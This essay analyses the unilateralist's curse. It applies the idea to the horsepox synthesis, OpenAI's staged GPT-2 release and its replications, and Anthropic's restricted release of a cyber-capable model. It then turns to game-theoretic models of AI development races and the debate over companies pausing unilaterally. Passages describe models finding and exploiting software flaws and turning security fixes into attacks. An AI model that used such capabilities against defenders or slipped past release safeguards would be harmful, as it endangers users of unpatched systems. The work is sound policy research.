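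Lentzos (2018), in *How do we control dangerous biological research?*, used the case to criticise American rules on research that could be misused. Horsepox was not on the list of agents requiring review, and the rules covered only government-funded work. Where the rules applied, they left the decision mainly to individual researchers. She quoted an example by the biotechnology researcher Gregory Lewis, in which a hundred scientists consider the synthesis and all of them must decide against it to prevent it.

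Experts still disagree about how much harm the paper did. In *Synthetic viruses*, Thiel (2018) saw no major change in the likelihood of smallpox returning, but he had edited the paper for PLOS One. Endy said the paper contained things he would not have known how to do. Noyce and Evans argued that talented scientists need no blueprint and that attempts to oppose new technology have always failed. They also stressed that the work demands rare skills and facilities. That would make it harder for terrorists to repeat, but it also weakens the suggestion that someone else would soon have done the same.

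In 2017 the WHO ended Evans's membership of the committee after he declared his relationship with Tonix. *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* (Koblentz, 2020) reports that almost nobody reacted when the company announced in January 2020 that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. Infection Control Today (2026) still described the horsepox vaccine as investigational in August 2026, ten years after the virus was synthesised, and Tonix Pharmaceuticals' *TNX-801* lists it as preclinical.

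A successful vaccine could have earned Tonix a government voucher that it could resell for potentially hundreds of millions of dollars. Evans says he would not profit personally. The case therefore involves both the curse and a conflict of interest, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

### Would conformity have stopped the mavericks?

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people would become less ready to act alone. The most serious objection, which they concede, is that the principle can also stop mavericks whose actions do good. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, would presumably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had followed the principle by imagining a vote among everyone with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people remember such successes better than the failures. They may be right, but they give no count of either.

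They also suggest that the imaginary vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted Ellsberg to leak the papers. Including them would help justify his leak. But if people can choose who votes, they can usually find a group that agrees with them, so the principle would restrain them much less.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" argues that the curse could have benefited humanity in the past and still be worth lifting now. Scholars were perhaps once far too deferential to authority, and the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. Since the Enlightenment, scientists have come to receive honours and prizes for originality. If the pressure to conform has faded, the curse is no longer needed to offset it.

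*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that the pressure to conform has not faded. People still conform by reflex and out of loyalty to their friends, and dissenters still risk lawsuits, lost funding and missed promotions. Finding a better way to do something is already hard, and a general principle of conformity would add another obstacle to progress. In fields that do call for caution, such as weapons technology, the essay argues that people already understand the dangers and that well-meaning individuals cause little of the trouble. It also notes that the 2013 version of the curse paper included a concession, missing from the 2016 version, that the principle might have required Galileo to obey the Church.

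The essay also credits Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman with doing good by acting alone, but these examples are weaker than they first seem. Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Tubman, who led people out of slavery, faced opponents with different values, not different estimates of the common good. Semmelweis wanted doctors to wash their hands, which any hospital could have tried and then abandoned. Petrov, a Soviet officer, helped prevent a drastic action rather than start one when he judged a missile warning to be false in 1983. One commenter similarly notes that Ellsberg's silent colleagues had often taken part in what the papers revealed.

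These examples support defying people who do not share one's aims, and taking risks that are easy to reverse. They provide little evidence about irreversible actions among people who share the same aims. The horsepox dispute also counts against the essay's claim about dangerous fields, because the specialists disagreed about how dangerous the work was.

### When institutions absorb the problem

Armstrong accepts the argument for the curse and asks where it matters in practice. Most large cities could probably afford to spray sulphates into the stratosphere, but he thinks one is very unlikely to do so over the objections of the rest of the world. Countries generally settle such matters through long, tedious negotiations, during which they share information and compare estimates.

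Some institutions benefit from individual over-optimism. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later testing is designed to catch them. Entrepreneurs should often try ideas that will probably fail, because society gains from the few that work.

Armstrong makes three exceptions. The first is rare, extreme events, which institutions prepare for badly because they learn from past problems. When critics challenged experiments that made flu viruses more dangerous, the researchers relied on internal reviews and other safety procedures meant for ordinary research. The second is weak regulation. Governments in the 1920s were not equipped to control pollution, so nothing stopped leaded petrol, and its designer should have taken much more care. The third is new technology, which governments seldom regulate in advance. A large company can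 bring a product to so many people at once that a later ban is unrealistic. Armstrong placed future AI in all three categories, three years before OpenAI had to decide whether to release its language model GPT-2.

His examples suggest a practical test, which is to look at what happens after the individual decides. Regulators review a new molecule before patients can take it, but nobody has to review a method between its publication and its use by readers. Even a working institution can fail to stop an action in time, as the court order against *The Progressive* failed to.

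### Where the curse is strong

The curse is strongest when many people who want the same outcome could each get the means to act, and when they judge the action separately, using different evidence or models. The harm must also be hard to assess.

Those conditions make a mistaken action likely. The damage depends on whether an institution can intervene before the effects spread, whether anyone can undo them, and how soon someone else would have done the same thing. A scientist with an unusual but testable idea can therefore mostly ignore the curse, but one about to publish something that can't be taken back, after several equally informed colleagues have decided not to, has good reason to treat their restraint as evidence against publishing.

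## What happens when AI developers decide about releases one by one?

A developer that publishes an AI model's weights gives up control of the model. If the developer discovers a danger a month later, it can delete its own copy but not the copies other people have downloaded.

Publishing an AI system closely resembles the model of the unilateralist's curse, because one developer can publish even if every other developer with a similar system holds back. Unlike in the model, the number of developers able to act grows over time, because training a system of a given ability gets cheaper every year. Dozens of companies may soon be able to publish a system that only one could build at first.

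A developer can instead keep the weights on its own servers and sell access. It can then watch what people do with the model, refuse some requests and, if necessary, switch the model off.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs. On familiar topics, about half of its attempts were reasonable. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that it would not publish the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and abuse. The company published a technical paper and a version less than a tenth of the size, but withheld the training code and data.

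OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2. It hoped to limit how many could do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called its release decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. Biologists and computer security experts had long debated what was safe to publish. OpenAI expected that AI researchers would eventually have to do the same, and its handling of GPT-2 was partly practice for that.

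Many researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence* points out that sharing models openly was routine in the field. The day after the announcement, Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) described a largely negative reaction from academics in language processing, who said the model was nothing special and OpenAI was seeking publicity. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* argued that withholding GPT-2 was unnecessary for safety and bad for future progress. The same magazine published a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which questioned the common belief that access to AI is good in itself.

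In May OpenAI named its approach "staged release". This means publishing a model in steps, by size or by group of users, so that people can observe the effects of each step before the next. The company published a version with 355 million parameters and shared the larger ones with selected partners. It published a 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model in November.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI did during the nine months. Its staff monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse, but nobody who seemed to have the skills or plans to carry it out. Researchers at Cornell University, one of OpenAI's partners, showed readers fake news articles that a person had picked from GPT-2's output. OpenAI reports that 72% of one group found them credible, compared with 83% for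 real *New York Times* articles. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism.

### Two student replications

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, decided to build the full model himself. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimated that the project took about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros. Google lent him the expensive hardware through a free programme for researchers. In June 2019 he announced that he would publish the weights on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to".

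Leahy believed that OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 was misplaced, and that models like it might even push society to deal better with online misinformation. He explained his reasons at length and asked for objections. Three members of OpenAI's staff talked with him for about an hour, which left him better informed but not persuaded.

Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. They focused on a different argument, that researchers would need to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns by the time somebody built a truly dangerous model. Publishing GPT-2 against OpenAI's wishes would weaken that habit even if GPT-2 was harmless. Leahy cancelled the release within a week of announcing it, though he still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2 itself.

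His replication turned out to be weak. In an *Addendum*, he admitted to several beginner's mistakes, such as mixing his test data with his training data. On a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, his model scored 109 and GPT-2 scored 8.6. He thought his model was probably less capable than the smallest version OpenAI had already published. He held it back anyway, partly because someone might save time by building a better model from it, and partly because publishing it would have undermined his message.

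In August a group at Brown University did publish its replication of the full model. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that two master's students with no experience of language modelling produced it. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at commercial prices, but Google provided it. The replica predicted text about as well as the original on most tests.

They gave two reasons for publishing. The first was that so many people could replicate GPT-2 that OpenAI's delay offered little protection. The second was that language models were the best available tool for detecting text written by other language models, so anyone defending against fake text needed one.

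The Brown researchers had tried several times to ask OpenAI about GPT-2's technical details, without success. Leahy got his hour with OpenAI after publicly announcing his plans. Meanwhile, OpenAI was trying to learn how far other replications had got, and Solaiman and colleagues say that it mostly failed. They concluded that the effect of publishing a model often depends on what others decide to publish, and urged AI laboratories to find better ways to communicate with each other.

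### Was it right to publish?

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Following OpenAI's example, the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington withheld the larger versions of a similar model, and the start-up Hugging Face decided not to release its own large model. But any one group could still end the delay by publishing its model. If each of five groups had independently had only a 20% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one would publish would have been about two in three.

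The Brown researchers reasoned that withholding the model was pointless because many people could build it. But some of those people had built it and chosen not to publish, and by the logic of the curse, their restraint was evidence against publishing. That evidence was weak in this case, because some of them were following OpenAI's example and may not have judged the question independently, and Leahy held back without believing that GPT-2 was dangerous.

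No disaster followed, and in November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, although it could not see what skilled criminals or governments were doing. The episode shows how easily one group can end a delay that others are keeping. It provides no evidence that ending the delay did harm. We also can't learn from it whether staged release prevents misuse, because there seems to have been little misuse to prevent. Leahy also gave up little by holding back, and a developer with a powerful and valuable model might not listen to critics as he did.

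Jack Clark, who worked on the GPT-2 release decision at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, looked back on it in 2024 and wrote that people who foresee risks from AI have a poor record of judging when they will arrive and how severe they will be (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). By then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20, so OpenAI could only have delayed the spread of such models.

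Even the delay depends on keeping the weights secret. In 2022 Stability AI offered access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before publishing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later, whereas serious research on a model's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years. Sharing weights with more partners improves the research but makes a leak more likely, by the same arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse. If each partner has a 1 in 200 chance of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak is 22% with 50 partners and 63% with 200.

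### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic used a staged release for a model with far more dangerous skills. The company said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had no plans to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model surpassed all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks Anthropic had used it to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

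Project Glasswing gave the model to defenders first. It let eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important programs use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use. Participants reach the model through Anthropic or a cloud provider, so an ordinary participant has no weights to leak. Simon Willison (2026), an independent developer, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

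By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 severe flaws, and Anthropic was inviting about 150 more organisations to join. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also said that a general release would require very strong safeguards, and that Anthropic had not yet built them and knew of no other developer that had.

One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. The company's head of product management told Nolan (2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*) that the timing was due to greater confidence in its safeguards. Nolan also noted that Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public just over a week before the release. Outsiders can't tell how much either factor influenced the timing.

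Fable 5 has filters that detect requests in risky areas such as biology and cybersecurity. In most such cases, the weaker model Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In early data, at least 95% of sessions never switched to Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that with the filters working, Fable 5 was about as capable at cyber tasks as Opus 4.8, which was already public. Vetted partners received Mythos 5, which has the same underlying abilities and fewer restrictions.

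The US government feared that hostile users would get around the filters. In mid-June it barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic suspended both for everyone. The government lifted the controls at the end of the month, after Anthropic had promised closer cooperation (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic could suspend the models only because it still held the weights.

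### How much time does restraint buy?

Anthropic alone could not stop such skills from spreading. In June it expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both showed, in the same month, one of the largest jumps in cyber skills that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen since it began testing.

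Restraint can still give defenders time to prepare, provided that they have access to the model and attackers do not. A developer that withheld its model from everyone would delay attacks but do little to help defenders prepare for them.

The lag between closed and open models gives a rough idea of how soon open models will match a new closed one. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI put the lag in cyber skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3, then the best open model in its cyber ranking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of four months in general ability for early 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions, but only four to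 six on public ones. Developers may be preparing their models for the public tests, in which case the private ones are a better guide.

The next table adds each estimate to 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

| Estimate | Lag of open models | When an open model would match Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber skills | 4–7 months | August to November 2026 |
| Epoch AI, cyber skills | 6–7 months | October to November 2026 |
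| Epoch AI, general ability | 4 months | August 2026 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8–10 months | December 2026 to February 2027 |

These dates assume an ordinary lag. Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance, so open models may take longer to match it.

The value of a head start depends on how quickly defenders can repair flaws. Suppose they know of 10,000 serious flaws and can repair 2,000 a month. A four-month head start would leave 2,000 flaws open, and five months would leave none. If they could repair only 1,000 a month, even seven months would leave 3,000 open. Speeding up repairs therefore helps as much as holding the model back longer. Anthropic reported in June that checking, reporting and patching flaws had become the bottleneck.

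A security fix can also help attackers, because it reveals where the flaw was. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. For six releases of Firefox, the model turned such fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

There is some evidence that defenders have used the time. In early November 2026, Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Alexander Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws. Nobody can say how much of the patching was due to Glasswing.

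Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers combined software originally designed for testing defences with cheap open models, or with access to other models bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC stressed that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and had gained no new capability, but could now attack faster, more persistently and at larger scale for less money. So the attacks show that open models can help attackers well before they match the best closed ones, but they don't show that Glasswing failed.

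The number of rivals also matters, because the head start ends as soon as the first of them publishes a comparable model without effective safeguards. If each rival willing to publish is equally likely to be ready at any time between 4 and 12 months from now, independently of the others, the expected wait with n such rivals is 4 + 8/(n + 1) months. That is 8 months for one rival, 6 for three, and 5 for seven.

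If seven rivals would publish, persuading one of them to hold back extends the expected wait before publication by about four days. If only two would, persuading one adds about 40 days, and persuading the other as well removes the threat of publication. One developer's restraint therefore matters much more when few others would publish. A developer that considers only the case with many willing rivals may decide that restraint is pointless and race ahead.

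### The added-risk argument

Defenders of publication often reply that people should judge a release by the risk it adds beyond that of models already available. A model could help a criminal write convincing spam, but withholding it protects nobody if ten equally good models are free to download.

OpenAI used this argument in May 2019, when it published the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 partly because it believed that many others could already train something as good. The Brown researchers extended the argument to the full model. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 similarly suggests that the new model adds little cyber risk as long as its filters work.

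The argument is sound for a single decision, and it is a useful check on developers who exaggerate the importance of their own models. It goes wrong when developers apply it repeatedly, because each release changes what is already available.

GPT-2 is a small example. The Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of text from three versions of the model on a scale up to 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said that the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to publish the full model. But OpenAI had published the 774-million version less than three months earlier. The full model's increase over the 355-million version, published in May, was more than four times as large.

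The steps were harmless in that case. But a rule might permit any release that makes serious cyberattacks at most 5% more common than they already are. Thirty releases could each comply with this rule and together make attacks more than four times as common (1.05 multiplied by itself 30 times is about 4.3).

Like the twenty countries considering sulphates, developers can also use one another's plans to excuse their own. If five companies are about to publish similar models, each can truthfully say that its own release will add almost nothing.

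Deciding what counts as already available is also difficult. A hosted model with filters is less available than published weights, since its developer can block a user or withdraw the model. A company that cited an equally capable hosted model to justify publishing weights would therefore be making the wrong comparison. The price of a capability matters too. The attackers in the NCSC's warning had gained no new capability, so a test for new capabilities alone would have missed the harm.

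One remedy is to measure every release against a fixed starting point, such as what was available at the beginning of the year, and to limit the total increase. The limit would cover small increases that build up over many releases. But the developer whose model exceeded it would be restricted partly because of other developers' earlier releases, and someone would have to track the total.

### What open weights offer

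Publishing a model's weights has large benefits as well as risks. Outside researchers can study a published model without asking anyone's permission. Those who study a closed model depend on the developer for access, and *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that they may fear losing it if they share unflattering results. The paper suggests that a neutral board should choose who gets early access during a staged release.

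Published models are also easier to adapt. People can retrain them for languages with too little text to train a model from scratch, a use that a large company might never find profitable. Within months of the first GPT-2 release, programmers had built a tool that completes code, and others were using the model for grammar correction and poetry.

Open models can help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach involving OpenAI. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic named Papadatos considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

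Glasswing illustrates a drawback of keeping access narrow. By June, about 200 organisations had access or were about to get it, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the best cyber tools. Anthropic alone decided who got access first. It sensibly chose organisations that maintain widely used software, but a small hospital outside the programme had to rely on others to find and fix the flaws in its systems.

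The suspension of Fable 5 supports arguments for both hosted and open models. It showed that a hosted model can be withdrawn when officials see a danger, and that a dispute between one company and one government can cut off every user in the world. People who had downloaded an open model could have kept working. For anyone who worries about a few companies or governments controlling advanced AI, that independence is a strong reason to want capable open models.

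Most of these benefits would remain if developers waited several months before openly releasing the few models with the most dangerous skills. Researchers could still study older open models, translators could still adapt them, and defenders would keep much of their head start. The delay would most hurt defenders without access to the best closed models. It would work only if every developer able to publish such a model observed it, and at present each developer decides for itself. The White House has a voluntary system for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but according to The Next Web, it reportedly does not yet cover open ones.

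## Should a developer that fears AI race ahead or stop alone?

Developers that share the same fear of advanced AI can either build it as fast as possible, so that a less careful rival doesn't get there first, or stop, hoping that their example or warnings will make the rest stop too.

### How a race wears down caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

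A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now riskier by ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

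s = µ/(en)

or complete safety if the result is above 1. Extra teams lower safety because each team then expects to win less often, and so loses less by making its own AI dangerous.

The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with µ = 2. The best possible team is then 2 points more capable than the worst, while a team that drops all its precautions gains 1 point.

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
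|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak must take risks to have any chance of winning. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. If hostility between teams is 1 and the runner-up is 0.3 points behind, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

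More teams generally mean more danger, but extra teams can reduce it if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. In this case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Every team in this model judges its situation correctly and chooses the best response to the others, so the danger comes from conflicting interests and would exist without the unilateralist's curse. The teams also have no reason to think they would handle AI better than their rivals, whereas real developers often believe they would.

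### Racing because rivals seem less careful

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies two players who can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. Deployment costs I. With probability π the AI is safe and the first to deploy wins a prize V, and otherwise each player suffers damage D. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are:

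- for deploying first, πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for letting the rival deploy first, −(1 − π)D

The damage appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. A player deploys as soon as V is above I/π, however terrible the disaster would be.

Suppose deployment costs 10 and the AI has an 80% chance of being safe. A player then deploys once the prize exceeds 12.5. But if an unsafe AI would cause damage of 100, deployment has a positive expected value only when the prize exceeds 37.5. With damage of 1,000, the prize must exceed 262.5. Tan calls the range between the deployment threshold and the break-even threshold the "suicide region", because players there deploy even though they expect to lose.

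Next, Tan considers a player who believes that its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Deploying first then brings an additional benefit, the "saviour premium", because it spares everyone the rival's riskier AI. The premium is D(π_self − π_rival), and the threshold falls to

V = [I − D(π_self − π_rival)] / π_self

If the player thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75% chance, damage of 100 halves the threshold for deploying to 6.25. At damage of 200 the threshold is zero, so the player would deploy even a worthless AI to stop the rival from going first. The more a player fears AI, then, the sooner it acts. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, each of whom has justified moving fast by saying his own company has a better approach to safety.

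The cancellation depends on the assumption that a player who waits will see its rival deploy anyway. Tan defends this by saying that the model describes a race already under way. But if there is even a 10% chance that the rival would hold back too, the size of the disaster deters the players again. The threshold without a saviour premium then rises from 12.5 to 15 for damage of 100, and to 37.5 for damage of 1,000.

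Tan also presents the saviour equation as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but this claim is too strong. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, the agents want what is best for everyone and nothing happens unless one of them acts, whereas Tan's players want a prize that only the winner gets, and each expects the other to act. The equation also leaves out errors of judgement, so a player who really is safer receives the same premium as one who wrongly believes it is. Because Tan's model always has two players, it can't show that mistakes become more likely as a group grows.

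The race looks much more like the unilateralist's curse if we remove the prize and add errors. Suppose five equally careful developers care only about preventing a disaster. Each judges its rivals accurately, but judges its own safety with a typical error of five percentage points. On average, the most confident of the five will overrate itself by almost six points and see the strongest case for going first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues, without Tan's mathematics, that even developers who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may determine the outcome.

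Tan proposes two remedies, legal liability for unsafe deployment and sharing the prize with the loser. In the example with damage of 100 and equally safe players, promising the loser 40% of the prize raises the deployment threshold to 62.5, which is also the point where the winner expects to break even by deploying. Sharing the prize would work on a developer who wants the prize, but it would not change the saviour premium, so a developer who sincerely overrates its own carefulness would still have that reason to hurry.

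### When fear favours restraint

Tan's players take their rival's behaviour as given. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects that assumption. It argues that a country or company that races makes its opponents more likely to race, so racing is not even in its own interest.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar conclusion with a model of two states that can pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of researchers, and that pausing carries none. They measure the harm of a catastrophe, C, relative to the benefit of winning safely, which they set to 1.

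In a simplified version of their model, fear can lead a state either to race or to pause. Suppose the two states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and a state that races against a paused rival is sure to win. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely.

| This state's choice | Its payoff if the rival pauses | Its payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | −0.15C |
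| Race | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If the rival races, the risk of catastrophe is the same whatever this state does, so the risk cancels out of its decision, as Tan argues, and it does better by racing. But if the rival pauses, a state that races creates a risk that would not otherwise exist. If a catastrophe would be more than about 2.3 times as bad as winning would be good, the state does better by pausing too. Two states that fear AI this much would be content to pause together, but neither wants to pause while the other races, so each needs to trust that the other will pause. Companies that want assurances before they slow down may have the same problem.

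In the full model, a rival's victory is less certain. If the feared harm is great enough, each state prefers to pause whatever the other does. If it is small, both race, especially when they are closely matched. Roussel and colleagues also find a range of cases in which the leading state pauses and the weaker one races, because the weaker state sees a small chance to overtake and is less afraid of losing control. Pausing is more attractive when the winner gains a smaller advantage or when there is more doubt that anyone can build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues' assumption that pausing carries no risk is optimistic, since even a patient developer could make a fatal mistake later.

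Companies that care only about profit might also hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. As long as the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In the simplest case, that risk doesn't depend on how far ahead the AI is. Then, if racing together makes profits grow 10 percentage points a year faster than pacing together, both firms are better off pacing once the risk exceeds about 10% a year.

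Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk from AI is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the strategies they compare. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and pacing (mutual restraint) are stable, so the result depends on what each firm expects of the other. At high levels, only pacing is stable. Restraint is also harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

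Armstrong and colleagues found that information made a race more dangerous, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model secrecy does. The teams in Armstrong's model choose their precautions once, so they can use information about a rival only to judge how cautious they can be without losing the race. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other, and each can punish the other for speeding up. So openness about capabilities probably helps while developers still have time to react to one another, but may be harmful in the final stage of a race.

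### The case against stopping alone

The same uncertainty about rivals divided people who fear AI in the autumn of 2026, when Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*, which argues against the call to "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". He uses the label for three demands, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, companies that take the danger seriously should stop, even if they expect the race to go on without them. Employees who take it seriously should quit, whatever their job. Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect others to continue. Alexander complains that SURA has "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

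He sorts strategies into Plan A, working for a global pause, and Plan C, everything else. He prefers Plan A but thinks it will probably fail, so he expects many of the good outcomes to come from Plan C. In Buterin's summary in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the more careful companies first widen their lead, then agree among themselves to pause when AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, and use the time their lead gives them to work on safety.

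Plan C needs careful companies in the lead and careful people inside them. A company that stops today gives up its lead, and an employee who quits leaves the work to someone else. If the global pause never comes, the least careful developers will then be ahead.

How much this loss matters depends on how well Plan C would otherwise work. Suppose a global pause would certainly prevent disaster and has a 10% chance of happening. Suppose also that SURA would raise that chance to 15% but cut Plan C's chance of success by a quarter. If Plan C would otherwise have a 40% chance of success, SURA lowers the overall chance of a good outcome from 46% to about 41%. If Plan C would otherwise have only a 10% chance, SURA raises the overall chance from 19% to about 21%. Two people who agree about everything else can therefore disagree about SURA because one is more hopeful about making AI safe in a hurry.

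In a reply to Buterin, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause by everyone, including governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He accepts that the companies might fail to agree, but he rejects the idea that the better side should then surrender. He says war is evil, but he would not ask Ukraine to lay down its arms, or any country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

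### What his critics answer

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, says Alexander's strongest point is the need to prepare for Plan A's failure. He doubts that SURA does much damage to Plan C in practice. It would if every careful person left every careful company, but only some people will follow the advice. He expects reasonable versions of it to help both plans on balance, though he isn't sure. He also argues that the world as a whole should prepare for both outcomes, but that each person or group doesn't have to, since some could press for a pause while others prepare for its failure.

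Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has a more basic objection. He sees little practical difference between Plan C and an openly nationalistic call for America to win the race, because in both, people convinced of their good intentions speed up a technology they consider dangerous in order to stay ahead of people they trust less. He borrows a test from Alexander's earlier essays and asks whether the world would be better if everyone behaved this way. Every developer that considers itself the most careful would then speed up. This objection is a moral version of Tan's saviour premium.

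Pace thinks Alexander's comparisons leave out the main problem. He imagines drug cartels in Mexico arming themselves to overthrow the government, and a militia arming itself to do so first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. A government that had just disarmed the cartels would be very unlikely to reward the militia.

The two sets of comparisons differ over where the harm comes from. A Ukrainian surrender would be harmful because of who would win, whereas a second private army is dangerous whoever runs it. Advanced AI may be dangerous in both ways, so whether a careful company should compete depends on which danger is larger. Suppose the company has a 40% chance of getting there first, with a 20% risk of disaster if it does and a 30% risk if a rival does. Its participation lowers the overall risk by 4 percentage points. But if competing with it makes everyone rush, and that raises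 the risk by more than 4 points, the world would be safer without it. Nobody has measured either effect, and a company has an obvious motive to underestimate the risk it adds by competing.

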